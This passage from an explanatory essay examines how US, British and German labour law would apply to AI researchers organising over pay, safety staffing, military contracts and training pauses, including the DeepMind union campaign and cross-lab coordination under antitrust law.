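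The courts have added a second exclusion, for managers. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), a case about purchasing staff, the Supreme Court excluded everyone who makes company policy and puts it into effect, whether or not they direct other people. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it ruled five to four that the university's full-time professors were managers because they set the curriculum, grading policies and admission standards, and administrators nearly always followed their views. The Court reasoned that, in industrial terms, the professors decided "the product to be produced, the terms upon which it will be offered", and the customers.

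AI researchers usually lack those decision rights, so most of them are probably employees. In *Yeshiva*, the Supreme Court also accepted that engineers who lead project teams can remain employees even though they plan and direct a lot of work. At OpenAI, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki are plainly managers. The members of its Safety Advisory Group are harder to classify, because they only make recommendations. The company could argue that they were managers if executives nearly always accepted the group's advice, and the members could argue that they were not if executives often overruled it.

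Evaluators might therefore lose their legal protection if their company gave them the power to stop a release. The researchers with the most leverage might also lack protection. A chief scientist who joined a protest could influence the company more than a hundred junior engineers could, but the company could lawfully fire the chief scientist for joining. Directing fifty AI agents does not make someone a supervisor, because the act defines supervisors by their authority over other employees.

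### Five demands

The table applies these cases to five things technical staff might ask for. Only the answers on pay are certain, and courts could decide the others differently.

| Demand | Does US law protect staff who act together for it? | Must the company bargain over it with a recognised union? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Yes | Yes |
| More people on safety teams | Probably, if the complaint is about workload | Over workload and jobs, but probably not over how thoroughly to test a model |
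| Disclosure of computing allocation | Doubtful, unless the allocation affects pay or promotion | Only if the union needs the figures to bargain over those matters |
| Refusing a military contract | Probably not | No, apart from the effects on staff |
| Pausing training | Probably not | No, apart from the effects on staff |

The wording of a demand can make a large difference to whether it concerns working conditions. Employees who ask for more evaluators because the model is dangerous are making a demand about the product, but if they ask because they have worked every weekend since March, the demand is about their jobs, even though the company would have to do the same thing to satisfy either. Similarly, a researcher at OpenAI who cannot get computing credits cannot validate her work, and if that holds back her promotion, she and her colleagues can reasonably call the allocation of credits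 a working condition.

Rewording helps less with the other two. Staff could ask for a right not to work on military projects themselves, which concerns their duties, but the company could then assign the work to others. A pause in model training would leave researchers' pay and hours unchanged. They could object that the next model will automate their jobs, and a union could bargain over severance pay or retraining. But Stewart's remark about labour-saving machinery suggests that the company could still build the model.

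A strike against a military contract might be illegal in the US, where the law forbids unions from striking to make one business stop dealing with another. In 1980 the dockworkers' union refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott unlawful despite its political motive. A company could argue that the same rule bars a strike to make it stop working with the Pentagon. The rule applies to any "labor organization", which can include an informal committee that deals with an employer over working conditions.

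### Scarcity as a substitute for law

Scott Alexander thinks researchers need not worry much about these distinctions. In a November 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that labour law matters most where an employer could easily replace everyone who organises. Few people can do frontier research, so if a dozen of the best threaten to walk out, a company will want to negotiate whether or not the law requires it to.

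Alexander therefore recommends skipping the secret ballot. At least two employees could put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union", or "OpenAI Research Council" if "union" sounds too hostile, and rely on the legal protection for concerted activity. They could begin with automation, which might attract colleagues who don't worry about AI safety. They could also demand fair dismissal procedures, figures on computing allocation, and a deadline for the outside evaluators that companies promised in September. Alexander thinks executives should welcome such a group. Nobody inside a lab can currently enforce its promises, and outsiders might trust those promises more if a group of employees would object publicly when the company broke them.

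Workers can still strike over demands unrelated to working conditions, but they lose their legal protection against being fired. Alexander expects AI companies not to fire the strikers anyway, since each engineer is worth tens of millions of dollars and dismissing dozens of them would be a public-relations disaster. He doubts a court would accept that the risk of extinction counts as a working condition, because extinction would harm employees no more than everyone else.

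The 2023 revolt at OpenAI supports Alexander's main claim, because the staff won with no union and no help from labour law. But Altman was on their side, and so was Microsoft, which offered them jobs. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is evidence against the claim. They were experts in a small field and the dismissals made national news, but the company went ahead. Alexander could reply that his claim is about dozens of researchers, not three.

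His proposal also leaves out most of the workforce. A dozen stars may not need legal protection, but the engineers who would turn their threat into a mass walkout do. Some of the stars will be supervisors or managers, whom the law doesn't protect. A company could not set up a research council to discuss pay and workloads, because the act bars employers from running or funding a labour organisation. It could lawfully create a council that dealt only with model safety, but employees who wanted independent representation on job issues would have to organise it themselves.

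Since 1938 the Supreme Court has let employers hire permanent replacements for strikers. Alexander describes this as a way of firing people after the strike, which slightly overstates the risk. Strikers who offer to return keep a right to the next suitable vacancies, and an employer can't permanently replace people who strike over its own violations of labour law. He is probably right that a lab would struggle to replace many frontier researchers at once. But AI agents can do more of the strikers' routine work every few months, and he expects automation to begin making researchers obsolete as early as 2027, so he tells them to organise now.

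A strike puts less pressure on a firm than a resignation if the work can wait. In the earlier bargaining example, the firm loses $15m over three years when a researcher leaves, or $1.25m for every three months. To cost the firm $200m, the value of its military contract, 160 researchers would have to strike for three months, or fourteen would have to resign. Each striker would give up about $2.9m in pay to cost the firm $1.25m. However, people are easier to recruit for a strike because they can return to their jobs afterwards. Strikers have the most leverage when delay is most expensive, for instance in the weeks before a large training run, when a few people could idle thousands of chips.

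### Bargaining across companies

Alexander's boldest idea is that employees could arrange a slowdown that their employers cannot. His example is the looped transformer, a model design whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Suppose OpenAI's leaders order researchers to build one, and Altman says that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. The organisers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried. If they would, neither company needs to fear that the other will build one first. Meta or the Chinese lab DeepSeek could still go ahead, but Alexander hopes that such a deal would set a standard that the industry could support or governments could use as a first draft.

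An agreement between the companies themselves would risk a lawsuit, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers' case is difficult because companies may copy one another, and a plaintiff has to show that they agreed. But several chief executives endorsed the same proposal at almost the same time, which the plaintiffs can cite in support of their claim.

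Employees have more freedom to coordinate than companies do. Congress declared in 1914 that human labour "is not a commodity", and the Supreme Court later exempted unions from antitrust law as long as they pursue their own interests and do not combine with other groups, such as employers. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused the miners' union of agreeing with the large producers to impose high wages on the whole industry and drive small mines out of business. The Court held that a union may decide on its own to seek the same terms from every employer, but loses its exemption if it agrees with some employers to force those terms on others.

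In the looped-transformer example, the result depends on whose idea the phone call was. If researchers at both labs decided on their own to refuse the design, and each group told only its own employer, they would be close to what *Pennington* allows. If Altman hinted that he would be glad to stop as long as Anthropic did too, the organisers would be carrying messages between two competitors. Alexander admits that the example may be borderline legal, especially if it looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the chief executives.

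Even the cautious version has two weaknesses. Union agreements are safest from antitrust law when they concern pay, hours and working conditions, and model design is far removed from these. Researchers who refused to build a looped transformer but continued other work would also be staging the kind of partial strike that labour law does not protect. Alexander thinks the legal risk is tolerable because human-level AI might arrive before a case ends and because the penalties would probably be weak. He may underestimate the penalties, since successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, although customers would find it hard to value a model that nobody built.

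Pamela Mishkin's Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is the most visible attempt to connect staff at different labs. It began as an informal side project to create "stronger safeguards", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Alexander writes that it already supports employees who want to organise and is investigating other models for doing more. A coalition of this kind can't make a company bargain, because that requires the support of a majority of the workers concerned or the employer's consent. It may be more useful earlier, when employees are deciding whether to act. Someone at Google who would act only if people at Anthropic did too has no easy way to find out whether they would, but a group with contacts at both companies could tell her.

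Alexander's contacts recommend Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers legal advice, to those who would rather resign or disclose information. He notes that Psst may suggest threatening to quit first.

### The union campaign at DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have taken the formal route that Alexander expects Americans to avoid. Their union drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and became public in May 2026, a week after the Pentagon contract. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, meaning Google's acceptance of the union as their negotiator. Nolan (2026) points out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only union members took part, so the result shows how committed they were but not how many of their colleagues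 agreed.

The unions CWU and Unite asked to represent at least 1,000 DeepMind staff in London. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the staff's four demands: an end to the Israeli and US militaries' use of Google's AI, the return of the weapons pledge, an independent ethics body, and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. Some staff also discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve core products such as Gemini. One developer told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that hundreds of employees had signed each of two petitions and that managers had ignored both.

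A researcher who spoke to Nolan saw the union as a way to regain the leverage staff had lost since Project Maven. The researcher wanted a seat wherever decisions are made, whether in ethics reviews, reviews of new deployments, or "even on the Alphabet board".

Google first replied that there had been no vote to unionise, which was true of the staff as a whole. By 20 May it had rejected what its spokesperson called the unions' request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). It offered to meet them through Acas, the public conciliation service. The spokesperson named the three subjects that British law would oblige Google to discuss, which included none of the staff's four demands.

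The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, complained that managers had left them to human-resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. Google answered that it had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union and had acted in good faith from the outset.

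By 1 December the organisers were campaigning for a vote they expected soon, in an office that Steinhorn puts at 1,200 people. They hoped more than half would vote. The unions would win if more people voted yes than no, whereas the rules before the Employment Rights Act 2025 also required yes votes from at least 40% of the whole group.

### What British recognition covers

Parliament created the present system in 1999 as a fallback for unions whose employers refuse a voluntary agreement. A union can apply if at least 10% of the workers it wants to represent are members. The committee decides which workers belong to the group, or bargaining unit, and can then order a ballot. If the union wins and the two sides can't agree how to negotiate, the committee can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce.

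Just deciding who belongs to the bargaining unit can take weeks. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes a dispute over how to treat managers among the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. At DeepMind, the same question could determine whether senior researchers with strong views on military work have a vote.

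The statute makes negotiation compulsory only on pay, hours and holidays. Parliament intended this as a minimum and left employers and unions free to agree on more. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers now cite this limit to argue that staff may not bargain over which contracts or technologies they work on. The law allows such bargaining but does not compel it, so a union that wins the ballot could put all four demands to Google, and Google could decline to discuss any of them.

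British law protects a union and its strikers only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because the dispute was political. But the presiding judge, Lord Denning, suggested that the union might have succeeded if it had first demanded that its members' contracts excuse them from taking part in broadcasts to South Africa.

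The right to refuse particular work is the most promising of the DeepMind staff's demands because it concerns what an individual must do at work. Senior judges have warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into an employment one simply by asking for a new contract clause, so a strike for this right would have a better chance in court if members were being assigned to military projects. A strike to end the Pentagon contract would probably fail. Staff could also lose pay in a "research strike", because a British employer can withhold it from people who offer to do only part of their job.

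Union recognition would still help Google's staff. In Britain, dismissing someone for union activity is automatically unfair, however recently they were hired, and the union could demand information it needs for pay talks. Managers would have to meet elected representatives regularly, and staff could raise other matters at those meetings, even if Google had no duty to answer. Because Google would have to negotiate on pay, the unions could also use researchers' scarcity to bargain for higher pay, then offer to accept less if Google agreed to an ethics body.

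Two former employees have already won a concession from Google without a union. On 21 October, Sofia Liguori told the BBC about a clause in DeepMind's contracts that forbids staff to criticise Google for the rest of their lives, and Andreas Kirsch published its text. Kirsch had complained formally in September without result. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, and within days Google confirmed that the clause in new contracts no longer applied after employment ended, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. By December Google was also considering changes to existing contracts, Steinhorn reports. British law already overrides such a clause when a worker makes a protected disclosure, so the rule Google gave up was only partly enforceable as well as embarrassing.

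Kirsch objected to leaving military work to executives' judgement, saying "Trust is not governance." Google tells its critics that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles. But executives wrote those principles and have already weakened them once. If Google ever agreed to put the right to refuse and the ethics body in a contract, they would replace some of that trust with rules that executives could not change alone.

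Union organisers have begun to reach other technology companies in Britain. In early November the union Prospect announced an agreement with Google that lets it speak to employees across the country (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*. Google said it signed to comply with the new employment law, which gives unions a right to enter workplaces and contact staff. Access lets a union recruit, but it does not oblige the company to negotiate.

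Meta, which has about 5,000 British employees, signed a similar agreement with Prospect. Some of its London staff had already begun organising with the CWU's technology branch, after Meta started recording how employees used their computers and cut about a tenth of its workforce. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that one of them changed their name on the company's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and told colleagues that 500 people needed to sign up. That is 10% of Meta's British staff, the share a union needs to apply for recognition. The organisers objected to monitoring, redundancies and unwanted transfers, which are much closer to ordinary union business than a Pentagon contract is.

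### Employees on German boards

Britain and the United States leave the choice of directors to shareholders or whoever the company's charter names. German law lets employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 workers, and half in most larger ones. The supervisory board appoints the executives and can remove them. Shareholders keep the advantage even when employees elect half the board, because the shareholders' representatives can choose the chair if the two sides disagree, and the chair has a second vote when the board ties.

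On a German-style board with employee representatives, Google's employees could not have stopped the Pentagon contract if the shareholders' directors were united. But their representatives might have known about it in advance, if it was important enough to come before the board. In April 2026, Google's staff did not know about the contract before it was signed. The representatives could not simply have warned their colleagues, though, because German directors, including employees' representatives, have a duty of secrecy to the company.

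German employees also elect works councils, which are separate from unions and deal with managers about daily working life. A company needs its works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform, and an arbitration panel decides if they can't agree. This rule covers programmes like Meta's recording of keystrokes, which the company's American employees could oppose only by signing a petition.

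Investors' usual objection is that employee directors would use their votes to take more of the company's earnings, and that owners would then invest less. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until August 1994, German law gave employees a third of the board seats in stock corporations of almost any size. A reform then removed the requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. They compared corporations founded shortly before and after the change. To separate the effect of the board seats from other differences between the two groups, they made the same comparison for a type of company the reform did not affect.

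The companies with employee directors invested more and had more capital, both in total and per worker. They also outsourced less and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce. Their employees were not paid more than similar people elsewhere, and employee directors had no clear effect on profits. The economists suggest that employee directors may have bargained over investment, or that regular contact on the board made it easier for owners and workers to cooperate.

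These results weaken the objection that employee directors would deter the investment that AI companies need, but they are less informative about military contracts or model releases. The companies in the study were mostly small, employees held a third of the board seats rather than half, and the economists did not measure whether employee directors changed what a company made or whom it sold to. The fall in outsourcing suggests that these directors used their influence at least partly to protect jobs, a subject on which American law would have required their employers to bargain.
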